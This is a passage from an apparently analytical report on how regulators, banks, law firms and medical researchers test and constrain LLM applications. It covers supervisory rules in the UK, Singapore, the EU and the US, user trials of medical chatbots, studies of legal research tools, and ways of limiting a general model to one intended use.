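UK bank supervisors use a wider definition of a model than US supervisors do. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has applied model risk principles to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition includes models with qualitative outputs, so an LLM that writes text can fall within it. A large UK bank would therefore have more reason than a US one to formally validate its chatbot.

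The FCA, which protects consumers, has preferred to apply existing duties rather than write special rules for AI. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a separate regime makes named senior managers accountable for their part of the business. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' wait-and-see approach and asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI. The request is reasonable, since the Consumer Duty does not specify how many bad answers from a bank's AI system would be acceptable.

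Singapore covers LLMs most explicitly. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines in October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). MAS's main expectations, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), are that firms make clear who is accountable for AI, manage its risks from development to retirement, and control the risks of AI from outside suppliers, all in proportion to the risk.

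The original proposal called for independent review before deployment and for monitoring afterwards, including of bought-in AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. Firms would also rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, according to a MAS release republished by Mondo Visione. In the meantime, firms have a handbook from an industry group. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* describes its advice on assessing vendors and on reviews before and after deployment.

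But firms have until October 2027 to put oversight and risk systems in place, and until October 2028 for controls over the AI life cycle, the part most relevant to testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS guidelines are also not law, although the regulator can consider a firm's compliance when it judges how risky the firm is.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms since January 2025 to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to secure rights of access and audit in contracts for services that support important functions. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, said in 2024 that investment firms keep all their duties to clients when they use AI, even if an employee consults a public chatbot without managers' knowledge. EU supervisors thus rely on the firm for most uses of AI, but for consumer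 credit decisions the AI Act also puts duties on the system's maker.

All of these authorities hold a firm responsible for AI it gets from a supplier. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) describes Singapore's version of this rule, which covers AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. Banks therefore have good reason to test the AI they buy, but the rule doesn't give them the means to do so.

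### Validating a model the bank cannot inspect

When a bank buys an ordinary credit model, it can ask the vendor which variables the model uses and which borrowers' records it was trained on. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still advises banks to understand a model's design, development data and performance. LLM developers seldom disclose their full training data, and they usually keep the best models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine their output, secret. Even a bank that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could not tell from reading the weights why the model gave a particular answer.

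This makes each part of validation harder. Validators can't examine the design directly, so they have to compare the LLM with other models on the same task. They often can't compare predictions with events, because much of what an LLM writes is not a prediction. If the assistant tells a customer that closing an account early costs 90 days' interest, the bank can check the terms. But if it describes the account as good for cautious savers, experts have to judge whether that is fair, and they may disagree.

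A bank can avoid contaminated public test questions by writing new ones based on its own customers' calls. It can test for discrimination by submitting pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This would reveal a direct effect of the name but could miss bias that works through postcode or job title.

US law requires a lender to give a rejected credit applicant the specific reasons, but an LLM's explanation of its own answer may not describe what produced it. A safer design would have the LLM copy income figures from payslips and a conventional model make the decision. Validators could then compare the copied figures with the payslips and test the conventional model in the usual way.

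A bank can therefore test its application well from the outside. This resembles the testing that the FDA suggests for medical products, and it leaves the underlying model largely unexamined. Large banks can bargain for test results, access to logs and warnings of updates, while small banks usually have to accept the standard contract. A bank may also never learn that a competitor has found a serious fault in the same LLM.

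### A savings assistant that strays into advice

Suppose a UK bank adds an LLM assistant to its app to explain savings accounts and investment funds. A customer asks what a stocks and shares ISA is, and the assistant explains that it is an account for investing without paying tax on the gains. The customer then writes that she is 61, has £40,000 in cash and will retire in four years, and asks whether she should move the money into the bank's global share fund.

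If a bank's assistant tells a customer that a fund would suit someone in her position, the bank has probably made a personal recommendation. The bank needs permission to give such advice, and it must first find out enough about the customer to judge whether the fund is suitable. A disclaimer saying "this is not financial advice" would probably not help, because the reply has linked a particular product to her circumstances.

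The bank can adapt model risk management to this problem. It would record in its model inventory that the assistant explains products and does not recommend them. It would put the assistant in a high risk tier, since customers can act on an answer before any employee has seen it. Staff from outside the product team would then write 500 conversations that begin with general questions and end with a request for a recommendation. Some of the invented customers would push for one, for example by asking what the assistant would do with the money. Two compliance officers would label each reply as information or recommendation. They would also mark a reply as a failure if the assistant refused to state the fund's charges, because customers need that information.

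Even if the assistant made no recommendation in 500 attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 0.6%. If 10,000 customers a month asked for a recommendation, up to 60 of them might get one from a system that isn't permitted to give it. The bank therefore needs a second safeguard, such as passing the conversation to a qualified adviser once a customer mentions their age or savings.

The bank could also repurpose the assistant to offer "targeted support", which UK firms with the right permission have been able to provide since April 2026. This means suggesting a product or course of action to a group of customers with similar circumstances. The LLM could collect the customer's details, and fixed rules could then choose the group and the suggestion. Testers could check every rule, much as the makers of the herb and drug app could check every herb-drug pair.

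If the bank makes a mistake, the customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation without a court case. A company also can't easily blame the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This kind of liability works best when the customer can see that something went wrong, as a passenger can when refused a refund. A saver whose fund falls by 20% may blame the market instead.

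The FCA's AI Live Testing, in which firms work out their tests with the regulator, could help a bank test an LLM-based assistant, but taking part is voluntary.

### What lawyers must do before they use AI

Law firms have professional duties, but no examiner regularly visits them and asks to see the inventory, as happens at banks. The American Bar Association (ABA) applied those duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The ABA writes model rules that states adapt into binding ones. Its opinions are advisory, but state bars and courts often follow them.

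The duty of competence requires a lawyer to have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do, but not to become an expert in AI. How much of the output the lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, the ABA says that a lawyer who wants an LLM to summarise many long contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found the summaries accurate.

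This is a small validation exercise in which the lawyer chooses the sample size. If a lawyer checked the summaries of 20 out of 600 leases and found no mistakes, almost 14% of all the summaries, or about 80, could still contain mistakes. That may be acceptable for a first look at a portfolio, but not if the buyer will rely on every summary.

A lawyer has to consider confidentiality before typing anything about a client into an LLM-based tool. Some tools learn from what users enter and might reveal it to others. The ABA says a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before giving such a tool information about the case, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. The lawyer should also read the supplier's terms, or ask somebody who understands them, to find out who can see the data and how long the supplier keeps it.

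Partners and managers have a duty to supervise, so they must set a policy on AI, train their staff and make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff follow it. Under the rules, an outside supplier is somewhat like a contractor who works on a client's file, so the firm should check the supplier's security and confidentiality arrangements.

Later opinions, including those Texas and Oregon published in early 2025, have extended these duties to particular cases. In December 2025, the New York City Bar Association advised lawyers who use AI to record and summarise conversations with clients to get consent and check the summaries they rely on. These opinions explain how to use a tool responsibly, but they don't set a maximum error rate or require the supplier to publish test results. Researchers have tested the accuracy of some legal research products, but a lawyer may buy one without reading their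 work.

Courts have fined lawyers for filing fake citations generated by an LLM, but those errors were visible in public documents. Most legal work is private, and a weak clause in a contract may do no harm for ten years.

A legal team that wanted firmer evidence could borrow from *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026), which proposes a written record for each version of an LLM tool and applies the method to criminal justice in California. Experts first choose the qualities to measure, such as accuracy and completeness, and a scoring scale from 0 to 1. The tool then does the same task on a set of inputs. A second LLM scores the results several times, and human reviewers may score them too. The second LLM should come from a different model family, because models tend to favour output from their own family.

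The team releases the tool only if its average score and its score on each quality reach the minimums the team has set. For example, a tool that scored 0.95 for clarity, 0.90 for completeness and 0.55 for accurate citations would average 0.80. It would meet a minimum average of 0.75 but fail a minimum of 0.90 for citations, so the team would not release it. Komarla and Szymanski also record the gap between the human and LLM scores, so experts can spend their time on the qualities the LLM judges badly.

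The team still chooses every limit and may set one at zero if it records that choice. This fits the principle that people who know the work should decide what is good enough. The arrangement protects clients only if somebody outside the team reads the record, and a firm has no general duty to share it.

### When a tool itself practises law

US states forbid anyone who is not a licensed lawyer to practise law. Definitions of this "unauthorized practice" vary, but non-lawyers can usually sell a blank form or a general guide, and usually cannot apply the law to one person's facts. An LLM that reads a tenant's eviction notice and drafts a reply is applying the law to that tenant's facts. The rules therefore in effect bar many products for the public, although a law firm could use the same LLM for the same task.

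The ban on unauthorized practice of law does not depend on how well a product works. In 1999, a federal court in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked questions and filled in legal forms, violated the state's ban. The legislature soon changed the law to permit such products if they carry a clear notice that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. Neither the ban nor the exemption required anyone to check how often the program produced a valid will.

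North Carolina came closer to asking for evidence. Since 2016, it has allowed websites to generate legal documents on conditions that include a lawyer's review of each template. This check is sensible for a fixed set of templates, but an LLM can write a different document for every customer. The lawyer would then have to review every document or a sample, and the law was not designed for sampling.

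The US Federal Trade Commission has used consumer protection law to demand proof more directly. It alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. In an order made final in 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. But a company can avoid this kind of case by promising less. OpenAI's usage policies, for example, prohibit tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement, but people can still ask ChatGPT about their eviction.

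### Garfield: approval for one use

England and Wales restrict much less of this work. Only certain "reserved" activities, such as conducting litigation, require authorisation, and ordinary legal advice is not one of them. A company can therefore sell an AI legal adviser to the public without authorisation, but needs it to conduct litigation for its customers.

Garfield.Law uses an LLM-based assistant to help small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The assistant can write a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter threatening a claim for £7.50, and it can prepare the documents needed to take the case as far as trial. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law as the first law firm to provide its services through AI.

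Before doing so, the SRA discussed the planned service with the firm's founders and looked at how they would deal with its main risks:

- The firm had to have a process for checking the quality of its work, for keeping clients' information confidential and for avoiding conflicts of interest.
- The assistant can't propose case law, because LLMs are prone to invent it.
- The assistant needs the client's approval before it takes each step.
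- Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the usual insurance.

Formally, the SRA licensed a law firm rather than software, but it asked about one product for one type of claim and accepted a limit on what the product could do. This is much closer to reviewing a medical device for its intended use than to granting a general licence for AI lawyers. The ban on proposing case law is especially useful because it removes a whole class of error, whereas an instruction to cite carefully would only make such errors rarer.

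The evidence was still lighter than a medical regulator would want. The SRA's announcement described safeguards but gave no error rates and did not compare Garfield's documents with those of ordinary solicitors. Philip Young, a lawyer and one of the founders, planned to check all of the output at first and only samples later, because the service can't remain cheap if a solicitor reads every letter. At £200 an hour, £2 pays for 36 seconds of a solicitor's time. A regulator should therefore most want to see results when the firm decides to move to samples.

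### What each sector demands before first use

| Product and place | What the rules demand before first use | Who checks | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device, US | Evidence for the intended use, often by comparison with an existing device | The FDA, for most AI devices | The FDA; the public usually gets a summary |
| Bank's LLM assistant, US | No specific test, only sound risk management in general | The bank's staff; examiners may ask later | The bank and its examiners, in confidence |
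| Bank's LLM assistant, UK | Independent validation if the bank is covered and the assistant counts as a model | The bank's validators, under supervision | The bank and its supervisors |
| Financial firm's LLM, Singapore | Testing and other controls in proportion to risk, from October 2028 | The firm, under supervision | The firm and MAS |
| Lawyer's LLM tool, US | Understanding of the tool, protection of client data, and checks that fit the task | The lawyer and the firm | Usually only the firm |
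| Garfield, England | Safeguards for small debt claims | The SRA, then the firm's solicitors | The SRA and the firm |
| Legal tool sold to the public, US | A way to avoid practising law, or an exemption | Courts and state authorities, usually after a complaint | Nobody, unless a case becomes public |

Outside medicine, people who rely on an LLM-based application almost never see the evidence from its testing. A bank has some good reasons to withhold it, since a full list of its assistant's weaknesses would help fraudsters. But the bank could publish how many conversations it tested, what counted as a failure and how many replies failed, without revealing the questions. Although customers would seldom read this, competitors, journalists and consumer groups would. A bank that had tested only 50 conversations might then be embarrassed into testing more.

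### People without a lawyer or adviser

The main objection to relying on professionals is that many people have no lawyer or financial adviser. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. In the UK, an FCA survey in 2024 found that only about 9% of adults had received regulated financial advice in the past year. When these people ask a general chatbot about a debt or a pension without consulting a professional, no solicitor or adviser is responsible for the answer.

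Supporters can reply that AI will let professionals serve many more people. Garfield is a fair example, because few solicitors would chase a £300 debt at their normal rates. But Garfield's clients are businesses that are owed money. The person who receives the letter may have no lawyer, and Garfield's solicitors owe that person far fewer duties than the client. A rejected borrower is in a similar position. The bank must obey discrimination law and give its reasons, but the borrower never chose the bank's LLM and can't ask to see its validation.

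Banning legal AI products for the public mostly leaves people with general chatbots or no help at all. A better rule would allow a tool for a narrow legal task once its maker had tested it for that task and accepted liability for its mistakes. Utah's legal sandbox, which tracks harm to clients, already works partly this way.

Testers of a tool that helps tenants answer an eviction notice could check whether it finds the deadline, recognises the common defences and sends complicated cases to a legal aid office. They should then compare tenants who have the tool with tenants who have the help available now. Many tenants never reply to the notice and lose by default, so even a mediocre tool could keep some of them in their homes. A law firm's private checks would not reveal this, because these tenants are not its clients.

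## Do model scores predict how an application performs with its users?

Regulators, banks and law firms would save a lot of work in judging an application if the underlying model's test score showed how well people would do with the product. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of this so far in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave members of the public an LLM that did well on a medical task and measured whether those people did well too.

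### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten short scenarios and responded as if they were the patient. They chose the service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led them to that choice.

Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. Participants got credit for naming any one of these conditions and lost no credit for wrong guesses.

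The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3 and one with Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times.

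| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

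The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that people using an LLM named a relevant condition less often than the control group, who used their usual sources and named one 47% of the time. LLM users and the control group were about equally good at choosing the level of care. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

The models' average of 94.9% for naming a condition slightly overstates their advantage over participants. A single match was enough, so a model that lists five possibilities has an advantage over a person who names one, and participants named only 1.33 on average. For a product like the urgent-care assistant, the level of care matters more, and the models alone got that right in just 56.3% of cases. The drop from model to user was therefore much smaller on that question, and a simple triage test of the models alone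 would already have revealed a problem.

### Where the information was lost

Information was lost in both directions between participants and the models. When given the whole scenario, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, but in conversation they did so in about 69% of cases, largely because participants hadn't told them enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out something important. In seven of those, the participant supplied more symptoms later.

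The second loss came after the model had made a correct suggestion, when roughly half of the participants who saw a relevant condition in the chat did not include one in their answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, so they picked out the relevant suggestions only slightly better than chance.

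The models were partly at fault. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to get emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended an incomplete US phone number and then Australia's emergency number. Participants also contributed to the problem by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one trusted an answer because the AI "seemed pretty confident".

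*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor results largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from users, but the figures above suggest that at least as much was lost in conveying the model's answers to users. An application maker can reduce the first loss by having the assistant ask better questions, but reducing the second requires a clearer answer, perhaps with one recommended action at the top.

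### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right. Overall, exam scores and user results were largely uncorrelated.

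An exam question states the relevant facts in medical language and usually offers a list of answers, so it leaves out most of what went wrong in the trial. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing part the "preformulation gap", the distance between what a patient first notices and a problem that someone has put into words. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

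The lack of correlation does not rule out a modest relationship, which noisy scores and small differences between the models could easily have hidden. MedQA had only six questions on tinnitus, so one lucky answer would shift that score by 17 percentage points, and all three models did fairly well on the exam. However, Command R+ ranked worst of the three at naming conditions on its own and best at mentioning them in conversation, although the margins of error for the conversations overlap.

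Simulated patients did far better than people, although they had looked more promising as a test because they hold a conversation. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time.

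The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. Where simulated patients were ten percentage points more accurate about the level of care, real participants were only two or three points more accurate. The two groups' accuracy at naming conditions was unrelated. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, while real participants' choices varied much more.

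The likely reason is that every simulated patient was the same fluent model with the same instructions. It would read the whole reply and describe its symptoms in an orderly way, whereas a tired person might do neither. Developers could build clumsier simulated patients, but they would need data from real users to know which mistakes to include and how often. This matters to regulators now because the FDA's discussion paper allows for virtual patients in benchmarking. Simulated patients are useful for finding faults cheaply, but developers shouldn't treat their success rate as a forecast of results with real users.

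### Made-up illnesses and old models

The participants in the trial were not ill and worked from written scenarios. Ethan Goh, who leads an AI evaluation network at Stanford, points out in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. This could change the results in either direction. Someone with a real headache can say exactly when it began and can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. They also have more reason to keep asking until they understand than participants who were paid £2.25 each. But they may be frightened or in pain, which could make the conversation harder.

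The other weakness is that all three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers reply that studies of newer systems for triage suggest the same problems remain. But most of those studies don't involve users, which weakens the reply. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), for instance, gave each chatbot all the information it needed in one message.

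University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged about half of emergencies. The researchers ran 60 cases written by clinicians under 16 sets of conditions, for 960 responses. The results are good evidence that a product released in 2026 could make serious errors on written cases, but they can't show whether patients using it would do better or worse than the product alone.

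The size of that error rate is disputed. The test made the product choose a single letter for the level of care, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that LLMs behave differently when they pick from a list than when they answer freely. It tested six leading models on the same 60 cases in four formats that kept the medical information constant, including a rewrite in a patient's own style with no forced choice, and concluded that the format was partly responsible for the failures. A low score can therefore also mislead if the test demands a kind of answer that the product would never give a patient.

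Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 trial, with a control group, on the leading models of 2026. The closest large study is by Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, who tested a symptom checker in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. They randomly assigned 13,917 participants with real symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini models. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four kept asking questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

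Later, 1,228 participants reported the diagnosis a health care provider had given them. Judged against these reports, the four versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the version that let users lead. Accuracy was similar whether the assistant followed a doctor's standard questions or chose its own. In 517 of the conversations, the assistant included the right diagnosis among its top five more often than clinicians who read the same transcript but couldn't ask questions of their own. In a separate sample of 1,509 people from the general population, the assistant's accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 77.7% among the Fitbit users.

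This suggests that ordinary people can tell an assistant enough about their symptoms if it asks good questions, and real symptoms may be easier to describe than a stranger's. But the researchers scored the assistant's list, not what participants concluded from it, so the loss at that second step could be as large as before. The study also had no group without AI. Instructing the assistant to interview the user greatly improved its performance, which supports testing the whole application.

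### When the layer around the model helps

In the earlier ALLMTS experiment, a pipeline of nursing guidelines raised one model's accuracy from 47% to 95%. Most of the gain came from finding the right document. When Janiszewski and colleagues only pasted the selected guideline into the prompt, accuracy rose to 90%, and the pipeline's yes-or-no questions added the last five points. Letting the model search the web raised accuracy only to 50%. A maker's claim that its product "uses retrieval" is therefore very little evidence of how accurate it is.

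Limbic, whose telephone therapy service is in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, has tested a layer that works between an LLM and the person talking to it. The layer checks each message for risk, estimates the person's state of mind, writes a tightly limited prompt for the LLM, and checks the reply before the person receives it. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 227 people to a live session with an LLM alone, the same LLM inside Limbic's layer, or a licensed human therapist.

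Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts on a standard scale of human therapists' skill in cognitive behavioural therapy, without knowing who or what had led each session. Giese (2026) reports in *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device...* that sessions led by models with the layer averaged 4.5, while those led by models alone averaged 3.2. The sessions with the layer also scored higher than the human therapists' sessions. The participants rated the AI and the human therapists about equally, so their ratings and the clinicians' measured somewhat different things.

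The researchers repeated this with GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. On their own, the models differed in quality, but inside the layer they all performed at about the same level. A clinic choosing among these four products by model score would have learned almost nothing about how their sessions compared.

Scores for the layer's individual parts would also have been a poor guide to the performance of the whole system, which outscored therapists. Several of them look mediocre on the F1 scale, which here has a maximum of 1. The part that detects suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse scored 0.69, and the filter for harmful replies scored 0.73. Giese notes that the company gave few details of these tests and apparently counted cases used for tuning along with those used for testing. The good overall result is still no reason to ignore the risk detector's score, because the trial hardly tested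 that part. The participants had said they were not at risk of harming themselves.

Limbic's evidence has other limits. Several of the researchers, including its chief executive, have a commercial interest in the result. The ratings cover the skill shown in one session, not whether anyone recovered. The company also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of its existing apps and found that 52% of those with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. However, the layer is most active during structured therapy sessions, so people who stuck with therapy got more of it, and they may have been more likely to recover anyway.

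### When a specialised product is no better

An added layer or a medical label can also leave users with a worse tool than a general chatbot. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared leading general models with specialised tools for clinicians. An updated version, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, which its maker says about 40% of physicians use. The general models did better on questions from MedQA and HealthBench, with a panel of three AI models marking the answers.

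Peer reviewers criticized this part of the work, and one wrote in the journal's published *Peer Review File* that the first version had "fundamental flaws". One concern was that the models might have been trained on the test questions, because both benchmarks are public. In response, the researchers collected 100 questions based on what physicians had asked. Three physicians from a pool of twelve judged each answer without knowing its source, and the general models again performed better.

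*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the argument that followed. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce it. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had asked for access to its system for a medical AI of their own. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed their interests properly. A later preprint put OpenEvidence ahead, but the company had helped develop and run the data collection and had paid the physicians who judged the answers.

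The test on physicians' questions is the most convincing part of either study, although fluent prose may have swayed the judges, as the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi suggests. Neither study can show that the specialised layer made things worse. OpenEvidence may run on a different or older model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the layer from that of the underlying model. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* includes the same caution. Most of the medical models in that test failed to beat several general ones, but the models also differed in age and size. Limbic avoided this problem by running each model with and without the layer.

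The tests also left out how clinicians use the answers. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, told Spichak that OpenEvidence gives better answers partly because its layout suits clinicians and it lists its references. A panel that ranks answers on correctness, clarity, completeness and safety would give little credit for layout and references, but these might be decisive for a doctor with only two minutes to spare.

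### Legal research and financial advice

Vendors promised lawyers that linking an LLM to a legal database would largely stop it from inventing cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this at Stanford in *Hallucination-Free?*, using more than 200 questions, some of which contained a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it. GPT-4 alone hallucinated on 43% of the questions, Westlaw's AI research tool on about 33% and Lexis+ AI on about 17%. The database helped, but much more in one product than in the other, although the two were advertised in similar terms.

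Those figures come from 2024 and are weak evidence about today's products. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of ChatGPT and three newer legal research tools on 200 questions. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, ahead of a group of lawyers at 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal tools, but they scored about six points higher for citing sound authorities. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, took part, so a firm that subscribes to their tools still can't look up an equivalent score.

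Both legal studies tested finished products rather than models alone, but the researchers wrote or collected the questions and graded the answers themselves. For example, a tenant who asks whether a landlord "can do this" may not mention the date on the eviction notice, and neither test would show whether the product asks for it.

In finance, an application's accuracy can depend heavily on how it finds documents. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 150 questions about companies' public filings. The model answered 19% correctly when it had to search a store containing every company's filings, but 79% when the researchers put the relevant filing into the prompt. Current models would do much better, but a bank's assistant still has to find the right version of the right document to answer correctly.

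Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing with customers in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* They had 64 people talk to LLM-based advisers about investments. The LLMs often matched a human adviser at finding out what people wanted, but performed poorly when someone's wishes conflicted. If an LLM got the person's preferences wrong, it could steer them towards unsuitable investments.

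The participants did not reliably notice bad advice. They were more satisfied with an adviser that had an outgoing personality, and trusted it more, even though its advice was worse. The study was small and involved no real money, but it suggests that a bank that judges its savings assistant by customer ratings could choose the version that gives worse advice.

### What scores can rule out, and a study to settle the dispute

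A low score is most useful when testers give the finished application all the facts and let it answer in its normal format. If the urgent-care assistant receives a full description of a stroke and still recommends rest, patients who forget to mention a weak arm are unlikely to get better advice. The maker can then stop development before putting anyone at risk. A low score for the model alone is a weaker reason to stop, because a good application layer can compensate for many of the model's weaknesses.

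If a model scores highly, an application built on it is unlikely to fail because the model lacks knowledge. But a high score can't establish that users will supply the decisive fact, recognise the right suggestion among several, or act on it. It also can't establish that they will do better than they would with a search engine, and users of the 2024 models did worse.

People who favour testing models may still be right that scores predict users' results for newer models. A stronger model might ask users for the information it needs and explain its answers clearly enough that their results improve with its score. A comparison of three models with similar exam scores, all used through one plain chat window, was too narrow to test this.

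A better study would test, say, 24 versions of an application, combining six models of widely different ability with four designs: a plain chat, an assistant that interviews the user, one that consults guidelines, and one that does both and ends with a single clear instruction. With 500 people using each version, researchers could measure its accuracy to within about four or five percentage points. The 12,000 participants would be fewer than in the Fitbit study, and paying them £2.25 each would cost £27,000. A separate control group would use its normal sources.

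Before the trial, the researchers would publish a predicted ranking of the 24 versions based only on the models' scores. If the ranking proved correct across all four designs, makers could reasonably skip much of their user testing. If the design changed the results as much as the model did, each finished product would need its own test with users.

Written scenarios would be enough for that stage and would let the researchers include emergencies safely. The researchers would then need to test the best few versions with patients who contact a clinic with real symptoms, with a nurse checking every case. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, calls performance in real-world triage the "litmus test" for such products and thinks human clinicians currently perform better at it. The researchers would record which level of care each patient chose after using the assistant,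 before the nurse stepped in, and compare that choice with the judgement of clinicians who later examined the patient.

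## Can a general-purpose model be held to an intended use?

A trial of the urgent-care assistant would provide evidence only about the kinds of questions its patients asked. If it later told someone how to adjust their insulin, nobody would know how well it did that. Testing a product for one use therefore protects people only if the product is limited to that use, and an LLM will discuss almost anything unless something stops it.

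### How makers narrow a general model

The easiest method is to state what the product is for. The assistant's maker could write in its advertising, instructions and terms that the product advises people how soon to seek care and does not prescribe. This statement affects the maker's legal duties and may deter some users, but the LLM will still answer a question about antibiotics.

Warnings in the replies are also unreliable if an application's developer leaves them to the model. Sonali Sharma and colleagues found in *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (2025) that 26.3% of LLM answers to medical questions carried a disclaimer in 2022, but fewer than 1% did in 2025. A developer that relied on the model for these warnings would have lost nearly all of them without changing its own application.

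Other methods act on the software, with varying force.

| Method | Example in the urgent-care assistant | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and labelling | The website offers advice on how soon to seek care | Nothing in the software; it only describes the product |
| User restrictions | Patients log in with a clinic account | Who can use the product, but not what they ask |
| Prompt instructions | The prompt forbids advice on doses | The model usually complies, but may not |
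| Input and output filters | A second model blocks talk of prescriptions | Only what the filter recognises |
| Retrieval limits | The model searches only the clinics' triage guidelines | Which documents it consults, but not what it learned in training |
| Fixed code | A program sets the level of care from the patient's recorded answers | The step that the program performs |

A maker can sort its limits on use by asking which would still work if the LLM ignored every instruction. The login would still keep out unauthorized users and the program would still set the level of care, but the label and the prompt would have no effect.

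Fixed code works best when the dangerous step is an action, such as sending a payment or changing a dose, because the maker can deny the LLM the means to do it. With advice, the dangerous step is the text itself. The assistant's maker could have the LLM ask the questions and show one of four messages that doctors wrote in advance. This design would rule out improvised prescriptions, but the LLM could still record an answer wrongly and trigger the wrong message. The design would also remove much of the flexibility that made an LLM attractive.

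### UpDoc: an LLM that does not choose the dose

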